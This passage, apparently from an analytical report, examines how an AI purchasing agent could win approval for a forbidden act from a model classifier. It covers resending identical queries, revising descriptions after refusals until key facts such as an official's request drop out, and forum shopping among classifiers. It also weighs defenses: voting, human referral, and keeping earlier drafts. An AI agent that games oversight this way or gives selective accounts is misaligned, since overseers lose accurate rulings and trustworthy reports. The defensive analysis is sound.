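### Telling correction from yielding

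One objection is that a good adjudicator should change its mind when given a reason. Courts hear arguments for this purpose, and Hadfield and Weingast require a process that is open to them. A classifier that never changed its rulings would never correct its misreadings.

Attempts to make models firmer show that a firmer model can also reject correct suggestions. In one of Shapira and colleagues' comparisons, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 still adopted it in only 27% of cases, even though half of the suggestions were correct. Sonnet 5 adopted it in 98%.

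Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar trade-off when they trained four small open-weight models. Training Llama 3.1 8B to withstand pressure cut its unsupported reversals on one fact-checking dataset by 32.9 points, but also lowered its rate of correcting wrong answers after seeing good evidence by about 50 points. Training for both goals together helped, but every model still failed to improve on both in at least one of four datasets. Grok 4.6's results suggest the trade-off isn't inevitable.

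An institution could base a test on Ma and colleagues' method. They send one message that disagrees without adding information and another that supplies relevant evidence, and they count the changes after each separately. To test rulings, the institution would use cases that a jury had already decided and continue each conversation in four ways.

| Message after the ruling | What a sound classifier does |
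|---|---|
| A request to restate the ruling | Keeps it |
| Disagreement with no new fact or reason | Keeps it, unless rechecking turns up a real error |
| A fact that alters the correct answer, or proof of a misreading | Changes it |
| A fluent argument that does not bear on the rule | Keeps it |

Yielding is the rate at which rulings change after the second or fourth message, minus the rate after the first. Correction is the rate after the third message, minus the rate after the first. A sound classifier has near-zero yielding and high correction. The institution should include approvals as well as refusals, because a new fact that counts against the agent ought to change "permitted" to "forbidden".

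Shapira and colleagues argue for judging a changed answer by the support the model had at the time, not by whether the new answer proved correct. By that standard, a classifier that drops a mistaken refusal because the agent complained has given in, even though approval was the right ruling. The exception in the second row is there because some models, such as Sonnet 4.6, recheck their work when someone objects.

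To apply that exception, someone has to establish that the error was real. Dutta and Moharir suggest requiring a judge to identify a substantive error before it changes a decision. But the judges they tested readily produced new justifications, so this requirement is weak on its own. A record made in advance would help. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's reply. A classifier could do the same with each ruling, and a reviewer could then check whether the supposed error appears in the original reasoning.

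A classifier that passes the test can still be misled by an invented fact, such as a safety warning that the official never gave.

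## Asking the same question again

Instead of arguing with a refusal, the purchasing agent can open a new session and resend the same description word for word. The classifier has no memory of the earlier session, so if its answers vary at all, the agent has a new chance of getting "permitted".

### The chance of at least one approval

Suppose the description has approval rate p and each query is independent of the others. The chance of one refusal is 1 − p, so the chance of N refusals in a row is (1 − p)^N. The agent needs only one approval, and its chance of getting at least one is

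1 − (1 − p)^N

If each query has a probability p = 0.05 of a favorable ruling, the chance of getting at least one is 64% after 20 queries and passes 95% at 59. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/p queries, which is 300 at p = 0.01 and 3,000 at p = 0.001. An automated program might send that many, though a person would give up long before then.

The formula overstates the agent's chances if the queries aren't independent. Some providers cache answers, meaning they store each answer and return it when the same text arrives again. If the association's API always did this, the agent would learn nothing from its second query.

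### When approval rates differ between acts

The formula describes one act. An institution also needs to know what share of all forbidden acts agents could get approved, and putting the average approval rate into the formula won't give that share.

Suppose a classifier approves 5% of first queries about forbidden acts. If every act has the same chance of approval on each query, p = 0.05, then 20 queries per act will get 64% of the acts through. If the classifier instead always approves 5% of the acts and never approves the rest, the average is the same, but 20 queries get only 5% through, as one query would. Most classifiers will fall between these extremes. For a given average, any spread in p lowers the share that gets through, because extra queries add little for acts that pass at once or almost never pass.

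The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe the spread. It is a family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters a and b and mean a/(a + b). If p follows this distribution, the average chance of N refusals in a row is the product of (b + j)/(a + b + j) for j from 0 to N − 1. For large N, this falls roughly in proportion to N^(−a), which is much slower than (1 − p)^N for a fixed p when a is small.

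Setting a = 0.1 and b = 1.9 keeps the mean approval rate at 5% but puts most acts close to zero. Half have a rate below 0.04%.

| Queries per act | Share approved at least once if every p = 0.05 | Share approved at least once if p varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 23% |
| 59 | 95% | 31% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 48% |

In the last column, making ten times as many queries reduces the number of acts still refused by only about a fifth. Acts with p = 0 never pass, so if they make up a share z of all acts, repetition can get a share of at most 1 − z through. Testing can't easily distinguish these acts from ones with a low approval rate. An act refused 20 times in 20 queries could still have an approval rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

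Researchers had already observed slow gains of this kind when language models attempted the same problems many times. The share of problems left unsolved fell as a power of the number of attempts, N, although the failure rate on any one problem should fall exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why. It confirms that the failure rate on each problem does fall exponentially, and proves that the average failure rate follows a power law, N^(−b), when the density of single-attempt success rates p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. The converse also holds under mild conditions. The long-run gain from repetition therefore depends on how many items have tiny success rates, which the average success rate doesn't reveal. Repeated sampling also makes attempts to bypass models' safeguards more likely to succeed, and the same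 mathematics fits those data.

An institution could use their method to test its classifier without sending thousands of queries about every act. It could estimate the distribution of approval rates from a smaller sample, then calculate what more queries would achieve. In tests on artificial data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent this way with between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the computation the ordinary method needed.

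More recent models also gain from repeated attempts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute let six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 submit answers repeatedly. Results improved on all five benchmarks where they studied this. The models could rework an answer between submissions, so repetition alone doesn't account for the gain.

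The simple formula can be far off for yes-or-no rulings. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide which of 1,131 records to keep for a literature review, then repeated the run under nominally identical conditions. The model kept 493 records the first time and 509 the second, or 44.3% on average. If every record had that same chance of being kept in each run, the two runs together would have kept 69% of the records at least once, but they kept 48.5%. The second run kept 55 of the 638 records that the first didn't keep, so asking again after a refusal worked 8.6% of the time.

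Fitting a Beta distribution to these counts puts a at about 0.09, close to the 0.1 in the table. Two runs can't show whether the curve has the right shape, and sorting academic records is easier to repeat than ruling on contested conduct. But the result supports reading the 64% figure as the result for one act with p = 0.05, not as a forecast for all forbidden acts.

### Why identical text can get different answers

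A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how the software then chooses a token. At temperature 1, it draws one at random according to the probabilities, so if a one-word ruling has a 5% probability of being "permitted", p is 0.05. At temperature 0, it always takes the token with the highest score. Even then, the same text often gets different answers, although it should get the same one every time.

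Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 would round to 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 would round to 101.

Providers process requests from many customers together in batches because this is faster. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the order in which the chips add numbers depends on the size of the batch. The purchasing agent's query may share a batch with a few other requests at one moment and many at another, which makes its scores differ slightly. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still give a customer different answers, since the customer doesn't control what else is in the batch.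 Fixing the seed of the random number generator doesn't help, because the variation doesn't come from random draws.

These differences are usually too small to matter, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that they can change the chosen token when the two top scores are almost equal. This can happen at many points when a classifier writes out its reasoning before it rules, and one different word early on can lead to a different argument. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) lists two other possible causes that earlier research has documented. Providers spread requests over different generations of hardware, and in some models the other requests in a batch can affect which parts of the network process a query. Customers can't see any of this, so Ayyagari could measure the effects but not identify their cause.

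Providers can serve a model so that the batch doesn't affect its output. For any fixed text, p would then be 0 or 1, and resampling would stop working. Rounding would still decide close cases, so the agent could look for a different result by changing a word.

### How often rulings change

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) reports the test closest to a model classifier's work. The researchers collected 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented, which suggests that the legal question was hard. A model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise it. For each case, the researchers then asked three models 20 times each, at temperature 0, which party should win. They called a question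 unstable if the 20 answers weren't all the same.

Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. On any of those unstable questions, either side could have got the ruling it wanted within 20 tries by discarding unwelcome answers. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in the weight given to each argument.

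The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. The correlations between their stability scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.18, and only 24 questions were unstable for all three, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Testing one model therefore reveals little about which questions another will answer inconsistently. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering and runs only at temperature 1, was unstable on 14 of 50 questions. It was more stable than GPT-4o despite the higher temperature.

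In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two good answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same task. This rate averaged 2.9% in about half of the tasks and 23.6% in the other half. At temperature 0, the overall rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

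Some of that variation probably isn't chance, because the software shuffled the order of the two answers between trials. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested the two effects separately on four small open-weight models. Repeating an identical prompt changed none of 100 verdicts for any model, while swapping the order of the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the model. A classifier that rules on one act has no answers to swap, so the 13.6% figure probably overstates what resampling alone would achieve against it.

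Other studies report that model judges usually give the same verdict when asked again. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which repeated verdicts matched more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), GPT-4o-mini made the same decision on about 97% of complaints when given the identical text again. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of items the same score in all three runs.

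These findings disagree in large part because the studies count different things. The table applies four measures to a single act with p = 0.05.

| What the study counts | Formula | Result at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that differ from the majority (Yagubyan) | The smaller of p and 1 − p | 5% |
| Pairs of runs that disagree (Ayyagari) | 2p(1 − p) | 9.5% |
| Cases where 10 runs aren't unanimous (Ayyagari) | 1 − p^10 − (1 − p)^10 | 40% |
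| Cases where 20 runs aren't unanimous (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme) | 1 − p^20 − (1 − p)^20 | 64% |

The same behavior can therefore be reported as 95% consistency or 64% instability. The first row matters to someone who reads one ruling, but the last row is the relevant one for an agent that can ask 20 times. Studies that repeat each question only once or twice can't measure that last figure.

How often a ruling changes also depends on the question. Ayyagari had four models compare chatbot answers, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature 0. On one benchmark of 5,000 comparisons, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed 4.9% of the time, but 87.5% of the comparisons got the same ruling in all ten runs. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The changes mostly cancelled out, so no chatbot's overall win or loss against the benchmark's reference model was ever reversed,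 and Gemini would have looked stable from the totals alone.

Resampling Gemini 2.5 Pro would thus gain an agent almost nothing when the case against it is clear, but two or three queries might be enough to get a favorable ruling in a close case. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern in Jev, a "decision model" that returns a choice with a probability attached. Over five passes, Jev's verdicts changed only where its average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6.

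The models Ayyagari tested also differed greatly in how often their answers changed between runs. On the same benchmark, two runs disagreed 5.2% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13% for Haiku 4.5. Ayyagari did not turn off caching, so all of these rates could be too low, and Haiku's low rate may partly reflect stored answers. Haiku was far less consistent on Huang and Zhang's arithmetic task, so a low rate on one task may not carry over to another.

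Newer models still give inconsistent answers on tasks similar to a classifier's. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled items in contracts three times under each of several set-ups. Its labels differed in 6 of 90 comparisons under one set-up and 9 of 90 under another. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a language-model judge called Luna repeated its earlier verdict on 71 of 82 items. Decision models seem more consistent. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), four out of five made the same choice both times on all 50 test items, and the fifth did so on 96% of them. GPT-6 Astra may hardly vary at all, since it almost never changed an answer in Huang and Zhang's main test.

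Nobody appears to have repeated Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's 20-call test on the newest models with equally hard legal questions. The available figures suggest that resampling would fail on most acts but succeed quickly on a minority that are close calls, and that the size of this minority depends on the model and how the provider runs it.

### Taking a vote

An institution can make its rulings steadier by asking the classifier several times about each query and returning the majority answer. With five votes, an act passes if at least three of them are "permitted". If the votes are independent, the probability of this is

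10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The table shows what this does to a single query and to an agent that asks for 20 rulings.

| p for one vote | At least one approval in 20 single-vote rulings | One five-vote ruling | At least one approval in 20 five-vote rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 6% | 70% |
| 0.4 | Over 99.9% | 32% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.6 | Over 99.9% | 68% | Over 99.9% |

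Voting nearly stops agents from using repeated requests to win approval for acts that the classifier approves only by rare accident. It also helps honest agents, since a permitted act with p = 0.95 now has a 0.1% chance of refusal instead of 5%. However, every ruling takes five calls to the model.

Majority voting helps much less in close cases, where an agent benefits from asking again. Of the comparisons on which Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers varied in Ayyagari's test, only 26% had a single dissenting run out of ten, and half were split seven to three or closer. Yagubyan found that one vote matched the 50-vote majority at least 90% of the time on stable tasks, but that unstable tasks needed 15 votes to do so.

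A majority vote also can't correct a classifier that is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose the association's rule forbids an act but the classifier approves it 60% of the time. Taking the majority of five votes raises the chance of a wrong approval to 68%, and taking the majority of 101 raises it to about 98%. Temperature 0 has a similar effect on a one-word ruling, because the software always picks the more probable word, which makes the wrong approval almost certain.

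Tests with known answers show such persistent errors. For *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), researchers asked several models each question on the American law school admission test five times. On an official test, leading models gave the same answer all five times to 92–97% of the questions, and their few mistakes recurred in all five samples, so the majority was wrong too. But on a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting raised GPT-5's score from 97.3% to 99.0%. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which tested models that grade essays, concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". In that study, between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats came from the temperature the researchers had chosen, so five votes at temperature 0 would mostly be identical.

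The vote count is still useful, because a split shows that the case is close. An institution could send every three-to-two split to a human jury, an option that the Knight First Amendment Institute essay allows for difficult questions. That would refer 58% of queries about an act with p = 0.6, but only 2% of queries about an act with p = 0.05 or 0.95, so few honest agents with clear cases would have to wait. The referral would also have to cover later queries about the same act. Otherwise an agent whose act has p = 0.6 could withdraw and ask again until at least four of the five votes were "permitted", which happens on about a third of queries.

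## Revising the description after each refusal

In adaptive search, an agent describes an act to the classifier, learns from each refusal how to revise the description, and asks again until the classifier permits the act. An agent that resends the same text depends on chance to get a different ruling.

Let p₁ be the approval rate of the first description, and let each later pᵢ be the chance that draft i gets approval after all the earlier drafts have failed. The chance of at least one approval in N queries is

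1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

If every draft has the same approval rate, this is the formula for resampling. Revision improves on resampling when it raises the rate. An agent that starts at 5% and gains five percentage points with each revision has a 56% chance of approval within five queries, compared with 23% if it sends the first draft five times.

In the supplier case, the drafts could drift from the facts. The agent begins with a full account that includes the official's message. After one refusal it moves the late deliveries to the front, after another it writes that the official "raised concerns", and after a third it leaves the official out. The description is now selective, although each change was small and the agent may not have planned to omit the official at the start.

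### What the agent learns from a refusal

An agent that receives only the ruling "forbidden" has to guess which part of its description caused the refusal. If the classifier also returns a score, such as a 40% probability of approval, the agent can see whether a change helped even when the ruling stays the same. If the classifier gives written reasons, the agent may learn the problem at once. A dishonest agent that reads "Forbidden because an elected official asked for the change" knows which fact to leave out, though the same explanation also helps an honest agent understand what is wrong with its plan.

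Experiments on other kinds of writing suggest that much of the gain comes from redrafting itself. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models wrote research projects and revised them twice. Some revised with a grading model's score and comment on each of 26 criteria, while others had the same extra time but no feedback. Other models then marked the final versions, which averaged 78% with feedback and 74% without. About half of the change in scores between rounds was within the grader's own noise.

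*Vibe Patenting* (2026) made a similar comparison with patent drafts for nine inventions. When a judge's report guided the revisions, the judge's score for drafts written with a fast model setting rose from 5.43 to 6.71. With only a general request to revise, the score rose to 6.33, 70% of the gain achieved with the report. The unguided drafts soon stopped improving, while the guided ones were still improving in the fourth round, so feedback may matter more in a long search. According to the study, a higher score from the judge doesn't establish that a professional would see an equal improvement.

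Feedback may matter more when the agent is trying to get something past the reviewer. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) told agents to evade a panel of reviewer models. The agents succeeded about twice as often when they received detailed feedback, including their past attempts, as when they received only a rejection. Using older models, Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2024) found in *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* that a critic's feedback helped agents phrase legislation so that the critic less often identified the company the legislation was meant to benefit.

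### Ten rounds of edits on 984 papers

The closest large measurement of the loop comes from scientific peer review, where authors want a good score from a model that reviews their paper. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) used 984 papers submitted to language-technology conferences, about a third of which were rejected. An open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each paper and gave it an overall score from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The same model then read the review and proposed an edit. If the experiment allowed that type of edit, the software applied it and sent the paper back for a new review. Each paper went through ten rounds.

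The researchers compared three editing regimes. The constrained regime permitted only cosmetic changes, such as clearer phrasing or a different order of material. The default regime neither forbade nor invited deeper changes. In the adversarial regime, the researchers told the editor to get the paper accepted by any means, including inventing results. As a baseline, the model also scored the unedited papers ten times.

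| Regime | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose | Rises minus falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 28.2% | 44.7% | 27.1% | −1.0 |
| Default | 25.3% | 44.1% | 30.6% | +5.3 |
| Adversarial | 28.5% | 35.9% | 35.6% | +7.1 |
| Constrained | 22.4% | 41.7% | 36.0% | +13.6 |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after cosmetic editing. But they also rose for 27% of the unedited papers, so the reviewer's inconsistency alone could account for three quarters of the 36%. Editing made the share of papers with higher scores about 9 percentage points larger (some 87 papers) and the share with lower scores about 6 points smaller. With this many papers, chance is very unlikely to produce such a gap, but the average effect was small (0.2 standard deviations).

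The effect was larger among papers that the conferences had rejected. Cosmetic editing raised 42% of their scores and lowered 19%, compared with 26% and 29% without edits. An agent revises only after a refusal, so these papers may better match its situation, although human committees, not the model, rejected them.

Qwen3.6-35B was an especially noisy reviewer, giving 79% of papers at least two different scores in three runs with the loop's review prompt. The study also compared each paper's first score with its last, whereas the purchasing agent would stop at its first approval and keep a lucky result from round four even if round ten would have brought a refusal. Counting the best of the ten rounds would raise the figures for both edited and unedited papers, but the published results don't show by how much.

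Permission to fabricate helped less than cosmetic editing, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the new material contradicted the rest of the paper, or that the model's guardrails kept it from inventing evidence. The guardrail explanation is only partly convincing, because the adversarial editor almost always chose to add descriptions of methods and experiments, and the study's definition of that edit includes experiments that nobody had performed. The comparison with the other regimes is also rough, because the adversarial percentages correspond to whole numbers of papers only if the sample was smaller, apparently 660.

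No human reviewers reread the edited papers, so some of the higher scores may reflect better writing. Clearer writing is a legitimate reason to score a paper higher, but it should change a ruling on conduct only if the first description was unclear about the facts.

### A single rewrite, and a loop with a pass mark

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a clearer effect after only one revision. They gave a model a paper and its AI-written review and had it rewrite the text, for about 25 cents. They tried this "paper laundering", as they call it, on 60 randomly chosen papers with 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every combination.

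Hatzel and colleagues modelled their default regime on this prompt and found no significant effect. Noise in the reviews probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Baumann and colleagues chose their papers at random, and random inconsistency should raise about as many scores as it lowers, so the average should stay about the same. But the experiments differed in other ways. Hatzel and colleagues removed instructions that might lead to substantive changes, and they made limited edits in each round, whereas Baumann and colleagues rewrote the paper. They also used only one reviewer, which was not among those Baumann and colleagues tested. Baumann and colleagues describe the changes as mostly stylistic but acknowledge that some rewrites added interpretations that the experiments didn't support, so part of their gain may have come from those additions.

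Both rewriting models came from OpenAI, yet scores also rose when Claude was the reviewer, though generally by less. An agent could therefore run the loop privately on one model and submit only the finished draft to another. An institution that relies on the second model's logs would see a single query. Hatzel and colleagues did not test whether their edits carried over from one model to another.

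*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a yes-or-no ruling because its simulated conference had a pass mark. A review system built on one model scored papers from 1 to 10, and papers that averaged below 6 went back for revision based on their reviews, for up to six rounds of review. A paper left the loop when it passed, just as an agent would stop asking once it got approval.

The first revision raised the average score from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 papers by human researchers and from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 papers written by a model. All the model-written papers had passed after two revisions, while 5% of the human papers still had not passed after five. The model-written papers reported results that a model had predicted without running any experiment, so rewriting could not supply the missing evidence.

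Part of the first rise is probably regression to the mean. Only papers with low scores went back, and some had scored low through bad luck, so they would tend to do better on a second reading even without edits. Hatzel and colleagues' baseline avoids this problem because it covers papers with high and low scores. But some of the improvement was real. Human annotators examined 174 problems, all fixable by editing, that the reviews had found in the model-written papers, and judged that the revisions had improved 81 of them.

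Li and colleagues also had a model polish the language of human-written papers without changing their content. The average score of one group of papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after the model polished 40% of the text. An agent may therefore get some of the benefit of revision before it receives any ruling.

### Who starts the loop

In all of these experiments, the researchers set up the revisions, and in the ones closest to gaming they told the model to aim for a better verdict or to avoid detection. The results show what repeated revision can achieve when someone asks for it, but not how often an agent told only to buy goods would start revising on its own.

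There is little evidence on whether agents search for favorable rulings unprompted. In a separate part of Huang and colleagues' study, agents sometimes exploited the way a task was scored without being told to, but they had no rulings from a reviewer to learn from. Alexander's experiment shows a more innocent version of the behavior. The writing model was invited to revise, and when a project lost marks on a criterion, it changed the relevant file in 76% of cases. A purchasing agent that treated a refusal as a fault to correct might search for an approval without planning to deceive the association, but that is an inference from a different task.

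### The theory of reused feedback

Machine-learning competitions have a similar loop. Entrants submit answers to a fixed set of test items, see their score on a public leaderboard, and submit again. They can overfit, tuning their answers to the peculiarities of those items instead of getting better at the task. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains why this happens and how to limit it.

Suppose the test set S has n items. The leaderboard shows R_S(f), the error rate of submission f on those items, as an estimate of R_D(f), its error rate on the whole population of cases. If an entrant fixes k submissions in advance, the chance that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most

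2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With 10,000 items, a million such submissions have about a 3% chance of producing any score that is wrong by more than three percentage points.

This guarantee fails when the entrant chooses each submission after seeing earlier scores. An entrant could submit many sets of random guesses, keep those that happened to score well and combine them. The combination would score well on these items by luck but do no better than chance on new ones. With an ordinary leaderboard, the possible error grows in proportion to the square root of k.

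*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) studied the general problem, in which an analyst chooses each question about a set of data after seeing the earlier answers. It proved that a suitable method can answer accurately even when the number of questions grows exponentially with the amount of data. Blum and Hardt point out that this method takes too much computation to be practical. They avoid the problem by guaranteeing only that the best score so far is accurate.

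The Ladder, a leaderboard method, uses a step size η. If a submission's error rate is lower than the best one displayed by more than η, the leaderboard shows the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it shows the old best score again, so the entrant can't distinguish a slight improvement from a complete failure. With η = 0.05, the displayed score can improve only about 20 times, so an entrant who makes 1,000 submissions will see an unchanged score at least about 980 times.

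This restricts how many different sequences of feedback an entrant can receive, and Blum and Hardt's proof bounds the error across all of them at once. With a well-chosen η, the worst error grows only as (log(k)/n)^(1/3), up to a constant factor. The result assumes one account per entrant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a 2015 follow-up, calculates that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

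An institution could apply the same idea to scores by hiding small improvements or by publishing no scores at all. But the Ladder can't protect a yes-or-no ruling, because the only possible improvement is from "forbidden" to "permitted". The Ladder would immediately report that change, which is the one the agent is trying to get.

A leaderboard misleads because its test set is a limited sample, so adding test items makes it more accurate. Collecting more cases would not stop a model classifier from responding to wording or give it a relevant fact it lacks. Competitions can also rank the final entries on a second, secret part of the test data. A second classifier would be a weaker safeguard, because it would read the same selective description and still not know about the official.

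### Whether to give reasons

Giving reasons for a refusal helps an honest agent. If the ruling mentions the official, the retailer can correct a misreading, or change its conduct and keep the supplier. Without that explanation, it may drop a permitted plan or repeat a forbidden one. Explanations also help meet Hadfield and Weingast's requirement that people be able to predict the label for a new case, since unexplained refusals are a poor guide to the next ruling.

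Feedback from a model can produce real improvement. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge model gave models one round of written feedback on their answers to medical questions, and a separate model graded the results. The average grade rose in all eight set-ups, by between 1.1 and 22.8 points. Using a separate grader makes it less likely that the answers were only tailored to the judge, though the grader was also a language model.

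A judge's advice may be harmful if the judge lacks the evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that answers got worse with each round of feedback from a judge that could not see the relevant material. On one set of questions, the feedback did no more harm than revising without it. Giving the judge the evidence helped with some judges but not others. A classifier that sees only the agent's description often lacks evidence too, so its reasons for refusing could mislead an honest agent as well as help a dishonest one.

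*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) gives a theoretical argument against institutions responding by keeping their rules secret. In its model, a decision-maker rules on one applicant after another, and each applicant can alter its reported features within limits. In the standard version, applicants know the current classifier. Those who can't get approved even by altering their features have no reason to alter them, so the decision-maker sees their true features and can learn from them.

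If the decision-maker hides the classifier, applicants respond to a weighted average of past classifiers. They may then alter their features even when they gain nothing by it, and the decision-maker sees reports that could have come from many different true situations. In the worst case, this multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ) or about k, depending on the circumstances. Here γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much weight applicants give to older classifiers, and k is the largest number of true situations that can produce the same report. At γ = 0.9, the first factor is 10. In the supplier case, k would be large because retailers with many different motives could write that a supplier had delivered late.

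The result assumes that the decision-maker learns the correct answer after every ruling, and that at least one available classifier would make no mistakes even when applicants respond to it strategically. An association might not meet these assumptions, because it may never find out about the official, and no classifier that reads only the sentence about late deliveries can be right about both an honest and a dishonest retailer. The theorem shows that secrecy can backfire, but it doesn't show that publication is safe. It also concerns the classifier itself, not explanations of individual refusals.

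Publishing the rule is therefore easier to justify than explaining every refusal in detail. A published rule helps honest agents before they ask, and it can specify which facts a description must include, such as any request from outside the company. Disclosing scores is the hardest to justify, since scores help an agent compare drafts but don't tell an honest agent what to change. Withholding reasons would slow an agent's search for a description that passes, but wouldn't stop it. In Huang and colleagues' study, agents that got only a rejection still produced an evasion in about a fifth of the combinations of model and task.

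A classifier could include in its refusal the part of the rule that applies and the fact that triggered it, provided that it reads the earlier drafts along with the next one. If the purchasing agent then left out the official, the classifier could prompt the agent to clarify whether the first draft included the official's request by mistake or the second draft omitted it.

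## Choosing which classifier to ask

A classifier that keeps an agent's earlier drafts can detect when a later draft no longer mentions the official, but only if the agent submits that draft to the same classifier. The purchasing agent could instead submit its latest draft to a classifier that has seen none of the others. This is called forum shopping, a term borrowed from the courts. Judge shopping is the narrower practice of steering a case to a particular judge within a court.

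### Picking a judge by picking a courthouse

Most of the 94 US federal district courts assign cases to judges at random. Some, however, assign each case within the local division where the plaintiff files it, and some divisions have only one judge, so a plaintiff can choose that judge by filing there. These divisions exist in rural areas where courthouses are far apart, according to ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'*.

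The best-known example involves patent owners. U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) recounts that Senators Thom Tillis and Patrick Leahy complained in 2021 about the concentration of patent cases in single-judge divisions, and that Chief Justice John Roberts called for a study. Plaintiffs later filed several controversial lawsuits in such divisions to try to halt federal policies nationwide.

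The usual defense of forum shopping, that the law itself offers the choice, is fair when the courts differ in convenience or speed but much weaker when the choice of judge nearly decides the case. A plaintiff can often sue either where the defendant is based or where the events happened, and a lawyer who ignored the differences between those courts would serve the client badly. The defendant can also ask the court to move the case.

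The retailer could use the same defense. If its association accepts rulings from three classifiers, a member breaks no rule by asking the one it expects to approve.

### What the legal remedies block

Random assignment keeps plaintiffs from choosing their judge. In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, decided that lawsuits seeking to block or compel a state or federal policy should go to a randomly chosen judge from the whole district. The Conference reasoned that a nearby courtroom matters less when a ruling will affect an entire state or the country. Other civil cases can stay with a division's only judge, and a plaintiff can still choose among districts.

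The policy was also weaker than it first looked. The memo to judges, *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts* (Van Tatenhove, 2024), used the word "should". According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Judicial Conference issues policy regarding random assignment of judges* (2024), three Republican senators, including Tillis, who had warned about patent cases, urged chief judges to ignore the policy because a federal statute leaves case assignment to each district court. Within weeks, Democratic senators accused a Texas district court of defying the policy and introduced a bill to write it into law. Brookings, in *Effort to curb judge-shopping at the federal courts explained* (2024), expected each district court to adopt as much of the policy as it liked.

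Under claim preclusion, once a court has given final judgment on the merits, the loser can't bring the same claim against the same opponent again in any court. The rule doesn't restrict the choice of the first court. Because it requires a final judgment, a plaintiff who draws an unfriendly judge may also try to leave that court before there is one.

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits that escape. A plaintiff may drop a lawsuit without anyone's permission until the defendant serves an answer or a motion for summary judgment (a request to decide the case without a trial). The plaintiff can normally sue again after the first dismissal, but a second notice of dismissal on the same claim counts as a decision on the merits. In effect, a plaintiff can avoid one judge but must then accept the next or lose the claim. The court can also make a plaintiff who sues again pay the costs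 of the earlier case.

### Asking the tax authority in advance

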